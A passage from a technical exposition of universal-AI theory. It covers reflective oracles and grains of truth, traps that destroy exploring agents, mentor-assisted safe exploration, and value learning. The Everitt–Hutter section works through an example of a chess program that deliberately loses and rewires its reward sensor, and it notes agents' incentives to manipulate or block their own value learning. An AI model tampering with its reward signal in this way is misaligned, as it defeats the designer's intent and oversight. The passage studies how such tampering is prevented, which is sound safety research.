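All these theorems assume that the true environment is in the class. This is harder to ensure if the environment contains other agents, which may be learning about the first agent while it learns about them.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayes-optimal players who repeat a known game forever. They proved that play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. The difficulty, called the *grain of truth problem*, is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the Bayes-optimal responses to a prior over that class.

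*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives ¾ if both cooperate and ¼ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other receives 0. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect. This response is a strategy of the same kind, whatever the prior. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

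Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the class is enough to make the Bayes-optimal response fall outside it. The class of all computable strategies has a similar problem, since a Bayes-optimal response to uncertainty over them is generally not computable. The class of all strategies contains every response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

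### Reflective oracles

A player might try to predict an opponent by running the opponent's program. If the opponent does the same, each program waits for the other and neither finishes. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, mentioned in connection with AIQI, as a way around this. It answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may use random bits and consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

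The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never print 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always print 1. If the oracle flips a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the only case in which a random answer is allowed.

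A program can use such an oracle to find another program's probabilities by comparing each one with ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. Ten queries narrow a probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. If a program might never print anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so the probabilities sum to 1. The mixture over all programs with access to the oracle is then such a program too. The class of these programs also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for the mixture and all computable policies.

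The 2016 paper also proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The construction lists all possible questions and builds longer and longer tables of approximate answers, backtracking whenever a table turns out to be inconsistent, until each entry eventually settles. Reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem because their random answers hide too much information.

A grain of truth is not enough for players who do not know the rules of the game, because a Bayes-optimal player may never make the moves that would reveal the rules, for the same reason that AIXI stops exploring. Thompson sampling solves this problem if every player uses it over the reflective class. Each player's environment is then in the class, so the theorem on optimality in mean applies to each player separately. For every ε > 0, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response therefore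 tends to 1 over time.

This result has the same limits as the single-agent theorem. It gives no convergence rate, and players who have all fallen into a trap still count as playing best responses.

### The 2025 results

The 2016 paper dealt mainly with unknown games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They provide a solution in which the players have priors over all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out, and their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

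They also extend reflective oracles from programs that print 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs, which gives a cleaner treatment of games with many actions and percepts. They confirm that some limit-computable Thompson sampling strategies converge to ε-best responses in unknown computable games.

The solution still requires all players to consult the same reflective oracle, though they don't have to agree on an equilibrium in advance. Many reflective oracles exist, and their answers can differ where the definition doesn't specify one. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one consistent set of mutual beliefs, which all players know.

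Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for a different kind of agent, one that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. The standard Bayesian update doesn't treat an agent's actions as evidence about the environment, but they can be evidence if the agent might be facing a copy of itself. If two identical agents of this kind play the prisoner's dilemma once, each expects the other to make the same choice. Each therefore compares a reward of ¾ for cooperating with ¼ for defecting, and cooperates. In a Nash equilibrium both would defect, because each would treat the other's choice as fixed.

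If the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to itself. A universal prior gives more weight to such similarities from the start, because a program for a world with two copies of one agent can be shorter than one for a world with two unrelated agents.

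## Environments with traps and agents that ask for help

Thompson sampling has sublinear regret only in recoverable environments, where the effects of early mistakes fade. Asymptotic optimality needs no such assumption, but it is an unsuitable goal for an agent in a dangerous world. Cohen and colleagues prove in their "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Cat" theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent explores so much that, with probability 1, it either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so.

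### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below 1 by some fixed margin, where 1 is the value of receiving the maximum reward forever.

The theorem covers any event, such as "the robot falls off a cliff". An event stays *accessible* if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More precisely, a type of situation that a program can recognize must recur infinitely often, and following some computable plan for k steps from that situation must cause the event with probability above ε, for some fixed k and ε > 0. Otherwise, the event has become *inaccessible*. Under the three assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible,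 with probability 1.

Now let the event be the agent's destruction. The theorem holds whether destruction is defined as a reward of 0 at every later step or as a state in which the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts. An agent is *incapacitated* if its destruction has become inaccessible. Such an agent can probably do little, because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that mental hospitals have to worry even about pens. The term doesn't fit a chess program, which never could destroy itself.

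The proof depends on a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose a robot keeps arriving at the edge of a cliff, and consider the plan of driving forward three steps.

1. Suppose that the robot takes the first step of this plan exactly n times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the edge.
2. A second environment is identical until the robot takes that step for the (n+1)th time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, because its program only has to count.
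3. The robot receives the same percepts in both environments and so behaves in the same way. In the second one, each return to the edge is a chance to obtain a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. Its gap therefore doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. The robot must take the first step infinitely often.
4. It is then infinitely often one step short of completing the first two steps, so the same argument applies to the second step, and then to the third.

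The argument goes one step at a time because a discounting agent can reasonably ignore a reward at the end of a long plan, but not a maximal reward that is one step away. It also applies to agents that act at random, such as Inq, which never permanently stops exploring and so eventually drives over the edge.

If each attempt at the plan has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts. Its chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero.

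The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. It applies only if the dangerous situation takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run, so they might survive a danger that arises more and more rarely. The No Heaven assumption is necessary because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from trying anything else. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore regardless, and Cohen and colleagues state that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

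An agent that has fallen off the cliff can still be asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better from the bottom and so its gap there is 0. The definition of asymptotic optimality only permits an agent to fall into a trap, but the theorem shows that in many environments an asymptotically optimal agent must fall into one.

Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought this unlikely, and although it bothered him that he might be missing out, he never tried. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to test the possibility.

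### What one question is worth

An agent that can't safely try an action may be able to learn about it from someone else. In the two-arm problem with a trap, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives the unknown arm a 5% chance of being good never pulls it, so its Bayesian regret is 0.025 per step.

Now suppose that a mentor knows whether the unknown arm is good, and that the agent can let the mentor choose the first action. If the mentor pulls the unknown arm, the arm is good and the agent keeps pulling it. If the mentor pulls the known arm, the agent does the same from then on. In both cases every action is optimal, including the first, so the regret is 0 over any number of steps, instead of linear as it was without the mentor.

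The mentor's actions are evidence about the environment, unlike the agent's own, because the mentor acts differently in different environments. If the agent will run for m steps, asking a question lowers the Bayesian regret whenever it reduces the reward by less than 0.025m units. A question that takes away 5 units is therefore worth asking if the agent will run for more than 200 steps. But for an agent with γ = 0.9, the information is worth only 0.25 units, so the same question is not worth asking.

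The example leaves out two difficulties. First, a mentor who always pulls the known arm, even when the other is good, teaches the agent nothing. Second, in a longer problem the agent has to decide when to ask, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that being able to ask is not enough without a way to make that decision.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

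Kosoy's agent has a finite list of N hypotheses. Each consists of a finite-state MDP and the policy the mentor would follow in it. At each step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. When it delegates, the mentor acts and the agent observes the action and its result.

The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε > 0 of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In a bandit without traps, even a mentor who picks arms at random meets both conditions. Always delegating to such a mentor would give linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than its mentor.

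The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take this action in one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. After each step, it updates the posterior and discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

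If the agent discards its chosen hypothesis in the middle of an interval, it takes actions that pass the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes.

In the two-arm example, the unknown arm is equally likely under the prior to be good or a trap. Suppose the mentor pulls it one time in ten if it is good and never if it is a trap. When the agent draws the trap hypothesis, it pulls the known arm itself, because the mentor might pull that arm under either hypothesis. When it draws the good hypothesis, the best action is to pull the unknown arm, but the agent delegates because the mentor would never pull that arm if it were a trap. If the mentor pulls the unknown arm, the trap hypothesis is ruled out. Each time the mentor pulls the known arm instead, the odds of the good hypothesis fall by 10%. With η = 0.01, the agent gives up on the unknown arm after 44 such delegations.

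If the arm is good, there is about a 1% chance that the mentor avoids it 44 times in a row, in which case the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. A threshold of 0.0001 would reduce this risk to about 0.01% but require 88 delegations. In other problems, the agent may walk into a trap because it has discarded the hypothesis that the action is dangerous.

The designer therefore has to tune the algorithm to the discount in advance. If the threshold η is fixed, the chance of a permanent mistake stays the same however patient the agent is, so its discounted regret doesn't approach zero as γ approaches 1. The threshold has to shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4), while the interval T grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). Kosoy's algorithm is therefore not *anytime*, the term for an algorithm that works for every time scale without such adjustments.

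With these settings, the regret in every environment on the list is at most on the order of (1−γ)^(1/4). Kosoy defines regret as the optimal value at the start minus the agent's value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With high probability, the agent delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. Ignoring constants, an agent with a time scale 1/(1−γ) of 10,000 steps has a regret of at most 0.1 and delegates about 10 times. At 100 million steps, the figures are 0.01 and 100.

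The constants matter, though. The regret bound also contains the factor

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t measures how much a mistake can cost if it isn't fatal. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 0, two hypotheses require a time scale of more than about 500 steps before the bound falls below 1, the most the agent can lose. A hundred hypotheses require more than 50 trillion steps, again ignoring an overall constant. The agent may do much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

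### Mentee and the pessimistic agent

Kosoy's safety check works because the agent returns to the same states and can learn what the mentor does there. In a general environment, no history repeats. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose *Mentee*, which resembles Inq but lets a mentor do the exploring. The probability that it asks the mentor to act depends on how much it expects to learn about both the environment and the mentor's policy. When it doesn't ask, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. If its horizon is bounded, then with probability 1, its probability of asking tends to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

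The experiment tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it asked for help on about 7% of the steps. Only its exploration is safe, though, because a wrong generalization can still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own.

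*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts alone. The agent selects environments in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across these environments is highest.

Suppose the agent now gives the good version of the unknown arm a weight of 97% and the trap 3%. A Bayes-optimal agent would pull the arm, since 97% is above the 50% threshold that applies with a trap. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent pulls it too, because the good version alone covers the required weight. With β = 0.98, it has to include the trap, so pulling the arm has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent stays with the known arm.

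An agent this cautious rarely explores, so it needs a mentor. At each step, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor to act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the sampled mentor would earn 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 25%. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

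Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of asking for help tends to zero. They assume that the classes of environments and policies the agent considers include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

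Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The proof uses the same kind of twin environment as the dogmatic prior. For an event E, the twin is identical to the true environment until E happens, then gives reward 0 forever. The ratio of the two environments' weights therefore stays the same until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent always counts the twin among its plausible environments, so any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

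Under a dogmatic prior, the twins kept AIXI from ever pressing a harmless button. Here they keep the agent from taking actions whose results nobody has seen, but the mentor can still show it that a button is harmless.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most (1−β) divided by the twin's prior weight. If the twin has a weight of 0.001, β = 0.99999 limits the risk to 1%. A universal prior may give the true environment and its twin far smaller weights, and β would then need to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all actions at first, which raises the weight of the true environment and, with it, the weight of the twin.

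If the mentor never causes a certain catastrophe E, a pessimistic agent probably won't either. This holds if some program could check for E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of environments, even if nobody can describe or recognize E.

The agent is just as reluctant to do something new and good. According to *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an agent cannot act if every action has some plausible account of how it ends badly, but more data can rule out such accounts for actions that have turned out well. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually need little help for any β below 1, but it gives no rate, so a very pessimistic agent may depend on its mentor for an extremely long time.

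### Irreversible steps and infinitely many states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for a finite number of steps in MDPs that may have traps, infinitely many states and no resets. When the agent asks for help, a mentor shows what it would do in the current state, and the agent then acts. The agent receives no information about rewards, so it can learn only to match its mentor.

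The agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to transfer what it learns between similar states. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers and assume *local generalization*. Under this assumption, suppose the agent copies an action that the mentor took in a different state. The probabilities of the next state then differ from those under the mentor's action for the current state by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. They note that without an assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy is simple.

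The agent trains a predictor of the mentor's actions by asking for help at random steps. At every step, it predicts what the mentor would do in the current state. It then finds the closest earlier state in which the mentor took that action, counting only states where the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

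Suppose that states have a single dimension, L = 1 and the agent runs for T = 100 million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the design works out as follows:

1. The agent asks at random on 1% of the steps, which is a million questions. With this much training, the predictor makes about 100 mistakes.
2. The distance threshold is 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of irreversible damage. Together, the mistakes add at most 0.01.
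3. Irreversible damage can cost up to 100 million units of reward, so the expected loss is at most about a million, or 0.01 per step.

About 10,000 further questions cover the unfamiliar states. The agent still makes mistakes, but only where a mistake can do little harm. As T grows, the harm from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes increases, so the total probability of disaster tends to zero.

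In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms and factors that depend on L, on how flexible the class of possible mentor policies is, and on how concentrated the distribution of the next state can be. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, as in the example. For n = 10 it is 21/22, and the agent asks on about 43% of 100 million steps. It would need 10⁴⁴ steps to bring this down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n, and that the agent needs a perfect measure of the distance between states.

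The designer also has to know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard trick removes this requirement by running the algorithm for a short time, then restarting it repeatedly with twice as many steps each time. This seems unlikely to work with traps, because the first short run has some fixed probability of ending in a disaster that no later run can undo. The expected regret would then grow linearly with T, for the same reason that Kosoy's algorithm isn't anytime.

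### The optimal policy or the mentor as benchmark

These guarantees differ in what they compare the agent with, and in where the comparison starts.

| Agent | Environments | What the mentor must do | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | A finite list of finite MDPs | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | Optimal policy from the first step |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | All computable environments | Follow a policy in the agent's class | Mentor, from the history the agent has reached |
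| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Any countable class | Follow a policy in the agent's class | Mentor, from the history the agent has reached |
| Imitating agent (Plaut and colleagues) | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalization | Follow a policy in a known, limited class | Mentor, from the first step |

Only Kosoy's bound compares the agent with the optimal policy, and it needs the strongest assumptions about the mentor. The other results allow a poor mentor because they only guarantee that the agent matches the mentor's performance. An agent that follows the mentor into a trap can have zero regret by this standard.

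The starting point of the comparison matters just as much. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so if the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T−1. Mentee and the pessimistic agent only have to match what the mentor would earn from the agent's current position. The mentor would also earn nothing from inside a trap, so the performance guarantee still holds there, as asymptotic optimality does. The pessimistic agent's assurance against traps comes from a separate safety theorem, which Mentee lacks.

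### Does a good mentor assume the problem away?

The hard part of acting in an environment with traps is finding out which actions are fatal. A mentor who never takes a fatal action already knows this, at least in practice. Kosoy's mentor must also act safely in every state, including those it would never have entered by itself.

Kosoy replies that no algorithm can avoid traps without prior knowledge of the environment. For any task that a person can do, someone already has this knowledge, and the problem is how to transfer it to the agent. A designer could try to write it down as a prior, but much of what people know is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalize. A mentor can instead pass it on by acting.

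Kosoy's agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose a task takes 20 correct actions in a row, each in a different state, and the mentor picks the correct action only 10% of the time. The mentor completes the task with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the mentor's mistakes are harmless, the agent can learn the correct action in each state separately and then complete the task every time.

The mentor doesn't have to recognize danger in someone else's plan, either. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human supervisor with a veto might fail to see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster. The same person might never carry out that series, because it is so complicated. It may therefore be safer to rely on what a mentor does than on what the mentor would forbid.

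These replies are weakest when the mentor is also uncertain. In the heaven-and-hell example, suppose the agent has no idea which action is safe and the mentor is justifiably 99% sure. Following the mentor's choice then lowers the expected regret over 1,000 steps from 500 to 10. The regret is still linear in the number of steps, and asking the same mentor more questions wouldn't reduce it.

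## Priors over rewards

The mentors in the last section helped agents that did not know where their actions would lead. An agent can also know exactly what it will see after every action but not which actions earn reward.

### The reward prior inside AIXI

AIXI's percept consists of an observation o and a reward r, so every environment in its class predicts both. One can split each prediction into two factors:

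ν(o, r | h, a) = ν(o | h, a) · ν(r | h, a, o).

Here ν(o | h, a) is the probability of the agent's next observation, and ν(r | h, a, o) is the probability of the reward that comes with it. A prior over environments therefore always includes a prior over rewards, even if the designer never thought about one. Under the universal prior, a short reward rule such as "1 whenever the light is green" has more weight than a rule with a long list of exceptions.

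Suppose a machine has two levers, and a green light comes on after every pull of either one. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in environment ν₁ and 0 in environment ν₂. The observations are the same in both environments, so the agent can distinguish them only by their rewards. As long as it pulls only the left lever, the rewards are the same too, and the weights of ν₁ and ν₂ keep their initial ratio. This is the two-arm problem without a trap, so with γ = 0.9 the agent tries the right lever only if ν₁ has a weight above 1/11.

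One pull of the right lever distinguishes ν₁ from ν₂, but not from a third environment in which the right lever gives 1 until step 1,000 and 0 afterwards. The agent can rule out that environment by pulling the right lever after step 1,000, but others remain in which the change comes later. At any time, the agent has tested a reward rule only on the histories that have occurred. On-policy value convergence covers only the agent's own policy, so the agent's beliefs about the rewards of other policies may depend on the prior forever. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, because its twin environments can copy every observation and change only the rewards that follow a deviation.

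The set of possible rewards matters less than the prior over them. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) shows that a Bayesian agent with only two possible rewards can do as well in the limit as one with any other set of rewards. This is because a reward of 0.5, for example, can be replaced with a coin flip that pays 1 or 0 without changing the expected reward. The agent may need more time to learn, however. One pull of a bandit arm is enough to tell a fixed reward of 0.5 from one of 0.6, but it takes roughly a hundred pulls to tell apart coin flips with these probabilities. Catt also notes that binary rewards cannot carry all the necessary information in some situations.

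### Learning a utility function

So far the agent has received its reward as part of each percept. A designer may instead want it to pursue something it cannot perceive directly, such as a customer's satisfaction. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed giving the agent a set of candidate utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single reward signal. A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history. LessWrong's *value learning* compares the proposal to AIXI, with the difference that the Bayesian average is also taken over utility functions.

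For a given plan, the value of the next action a is

V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′),

where the outer sum runs over the complete histories h′ that may result and the inner sum over the candidate functions. The agent judges each future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold after that future, so it can count on learning more before it has to commit itself.

*Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to the customer's workplace or home. Suppose delivering to the right address has a utility of 1 and delivering to the wrong one has a utility of 0, and the drone assigns a 60% probability to the workplace being right. Delivering there without asking has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can ask first, and the delay lowers the utility by 0.1, asking has an expected utility of 0.9, since the drone will then know the right address.

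This works only if the drone knows how the customer's answers depend on what the customer wants. Dewey's method therefore requires the designer to specify the probability of each piece of evidence under each candidate utility function U. If an answer is equally probable under every candidate, the drone learns nothing from it. If the designer has accidentally swapped the meanings of "home" and "work", each answer makes the drone more confident of the wrong address. The customer's unhappiness won't correct the mistake unless the designer has also specified how unhappiness counts as evidence.

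### When the agent can change the evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward signal itself as evidence. A judge with the true utility function u\* sees the state s of the world and sends the reward u\*(s). The agent receives a reward r, which equals u\*(s) unless something has altered the signal on the way. The agent takes only one action, with value

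V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate functions. B contains the agent's predictions about states and received rewards, and C its beliefs about utility. To update C, the agent keeps the functions for which u(s) equals the reward it received.

Their example is a chess program that can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It can also rewire its reward sensor so that the sensor always reads 1. There are two candidate utility functions:

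| Function | Weight | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

With a working sensor, losing has a value of ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 1 = −⅓ and the neutral position has a value of 0, so the program should avoid losing. But if it loses and also rewires the sensor, it receives a reward of 1. This rules out u₁, which assigns −1 to a loss, and leaves only u₂, which assigns 1. The program therefore loses on purpose and rewires its sensor.

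This happens in general because every function that survives the update has u(s) = r. The posterior average of u(s) is therefore also r, so V(a) is the expected received reward. The agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes its reward signal, even though it started out uncertain about its utility function.

The program's error is that it predicts with certainty that the rewired sensor will read 1, yet updates its beliefs about utility as if the reading came from the judge. If it accounted for the rewiring, the reading would be equally likely under u₁ and u₂, and their weights would stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Whenever a Bayesian agent uses the correct probabilities for the evidence, and its action doesn't change the true utility function, the average posterior equals the prior, so the agent can't expect even an informative action to shift its belief towards a particular function. Everitt and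 Hutter relate this condition to a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines agents that have an incentive to manipulate how they learn their values.

They enforce the condition by restricting the agent's actions. An action is allowed only if, in every state it may lead to, B and C give each possible reward the same probability. Losing and rewiring fails this test, since B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it only 1/3. For allowed actions, the value simplifies to

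V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

which contains the prior C(u) and no longer contains the reward. The program then prefers the neutral position, as it should.

If the agent maximized this simpler formula directly over several steps, the weights C(u) would change as it learned, and it would later pursue a different average of the utility functions. The agent would then have a reason to prevent its own learning. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by keeping the posterior in the definition of value and restricting only the actions.

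Three assumptions connect the received reward to u\*: B and C must agree in every state with a working sensor, the agent must have at least one allowed action, and the signal must stay intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. A designer who already has B can derive the weights C(u) by solving a system of linear equations for a few states where the sensor certainly works. In a test with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten candidate functions, two such states were enough. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only allowed actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor intact.

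The theorem covers only a single action and a single reward. It removes the incentive to tamper but does not rule out accidents. In the neutral position, for example, both functions assign 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The same difficulties arise when the evidence is a person's actions or advice, as with the mentors above. The designer must then specify how likely a person with utility function u is to take each action, and the agent may again gain by influencing what it sees.

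### A reward that leaves no evidence

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an example in which the agent has nothing to learn from, because it never perceives the reward and its observation is the same at every step. The agent starts in a state with reward ½ and at each step takes action a₊ or a₋. Under hypothesis T₊, a₊ always leads to a state with reward 1 and a₋ to a state with reward 0. Under hypothesis T₋, their effects are swapped.

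There is no trap, since each action has the same effect in every state and a mistake loses only one step's reward. Unlike in heaven and hell, an agent that learned which hypothesis is true could still act on that knowledge.

If both hypotheses have prior weight ½, the agent's expected reward is ½ at every step, whatever it does. Kosoy adds up the discounted rewards without dividing by the total discount weight, so for γ = 0.9 every policy has an expected utility of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would receive ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step, totaling 0.5 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5. The Bayesian regret is therefore 4.5 for every policy. It grows with γ and is 49.5 for γ = 0.99.

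One might try to turn this into an ordinary problem by showing the agent the expected value of the hidden reward, given its history. In the example, this visible reward is always ½. The replacement never changes the expected utility of a policy, because averaging the conditional expectations over histories gives back the original expectation. The Bayes-optimal policies therefore also stay the same. The benchmark, however, falls:

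| | Hidden reward | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy | 5 | 5 |
| Agent that knows the hypothesis | 9.5 | 5 |
| Bayesian regret | 4.5 | 0 |

The regret vanishes although the agent gets no more of the hidden reward than before. After the replacement, even the agent that knows the hypothesis receives ½ at every step, because the new reward rule averages over both hypotheses. We would therefore learn little about the original problem from a proof of low regret for the new one. Kosoy adds that the new reward rule is more complicated, so a standard learning algorithm may need much more computation.

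The original problem would be learnable if the agent could inspect the state. Suppose the agent takes a₊ once and then uses one step, without reward, to check whether it reached the good state. For γ = 0.9, its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0 + 7.29 = 8.24, and the Bayesian regret is 1.26. As γ approaches 1, this regret approaches 1.5, whereas it would grow without limit if the agent could not inspect the state.

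### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy therefore defines rewards in terms of what the agent could observe. An *instrumental state* is a complete description of how the environment would respond, from now on, to any actions the agent might take. Two situations that no experiment can tell apart are the same instrumental state. In the example with a single observation, the states with rewards 0 and 1 are the same instrumental state, so they would have to get the same reward.

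An *instrumental reward function* assigns a reward to each instrumental state and meets two further conditions:

- It is *affine*, meaning that a random mixture of states gets the average of their rewards. Suppose a lamp has a switch that works only once. In one state the lamp will light, in another it won't, and in a third a coin flip inside the lamp will decide. No experiment can distinguish the coin flip from an even chance of being in either of the other two states, so its reward has to be the average of theirs.
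- It is *continuous*, so differences that show only in the distant future can change the reward only slightly. "Reward 1 if the lamp ever lights" breaks this condition, because a lamp that first lights after a billion presses would get 1 and a lamp that never lights would get 0.

An *experiment* consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually in every environment and a rule that turns the resulting history into a score. The score may vary from one run to the next. Kosoy proves that the expected score of any experiment with bounded scores is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

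The construction starts with an approximation to the reward function that depends only on the next few steps, then adds a series of corrections that extend further and further into the future. By continuity, the corrections can be chosen so that their maximum sizes sum to less than 1. Each correction depends on finitely many steps, so some experiment of fixed length estimates it. The agent picks one part of the series at random, with larger parts more likely, runs the matching experiment and scales up the score so that its average is correct. The scaling factor is less than 2, so the score lies between −2 and 2.

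An experiment can destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. Levers outside the box control machinery that bends scrap metal, and the sounds from inside give only hints of the result. The agent can open a shutter and look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. It therefore has to look occasionally to learn how the levers work, but keep the shutter closed most of the time.

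Kosoy also allows rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the agent's history. But for any policy and any prior, some reward of this kind makes the policy Bayes-optimal, such as one that rewards the agent for every history in which it has followed the policy. A reward that depends only on the state of the environment is a better model of an agent with a goal in the world.

### A cube-root regret bound

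Kosoy proves a regret bound for finite MDPs in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know how the reward depends on it. The example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how the reward depends on the instrumental state and has an experiment that estimates the reward. The experiment's expected length must be at most t from any state. The span, which measures how much reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state, must be below a bound τ for every MDP in the class, which excludes traps. The prior must match the distribution from which the true MDP is drawn, since the theorem concerns Bayesian regret.

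On a scale where values lie between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret as γ approaches 1 is then at most of the order

((τ + t) · D · (1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ)))^(1/3),

where D measures the complexity of the class of possible reward functions. The algorithm is posterior sampling with episodes of random length, and it runs the experiment once between episodes.

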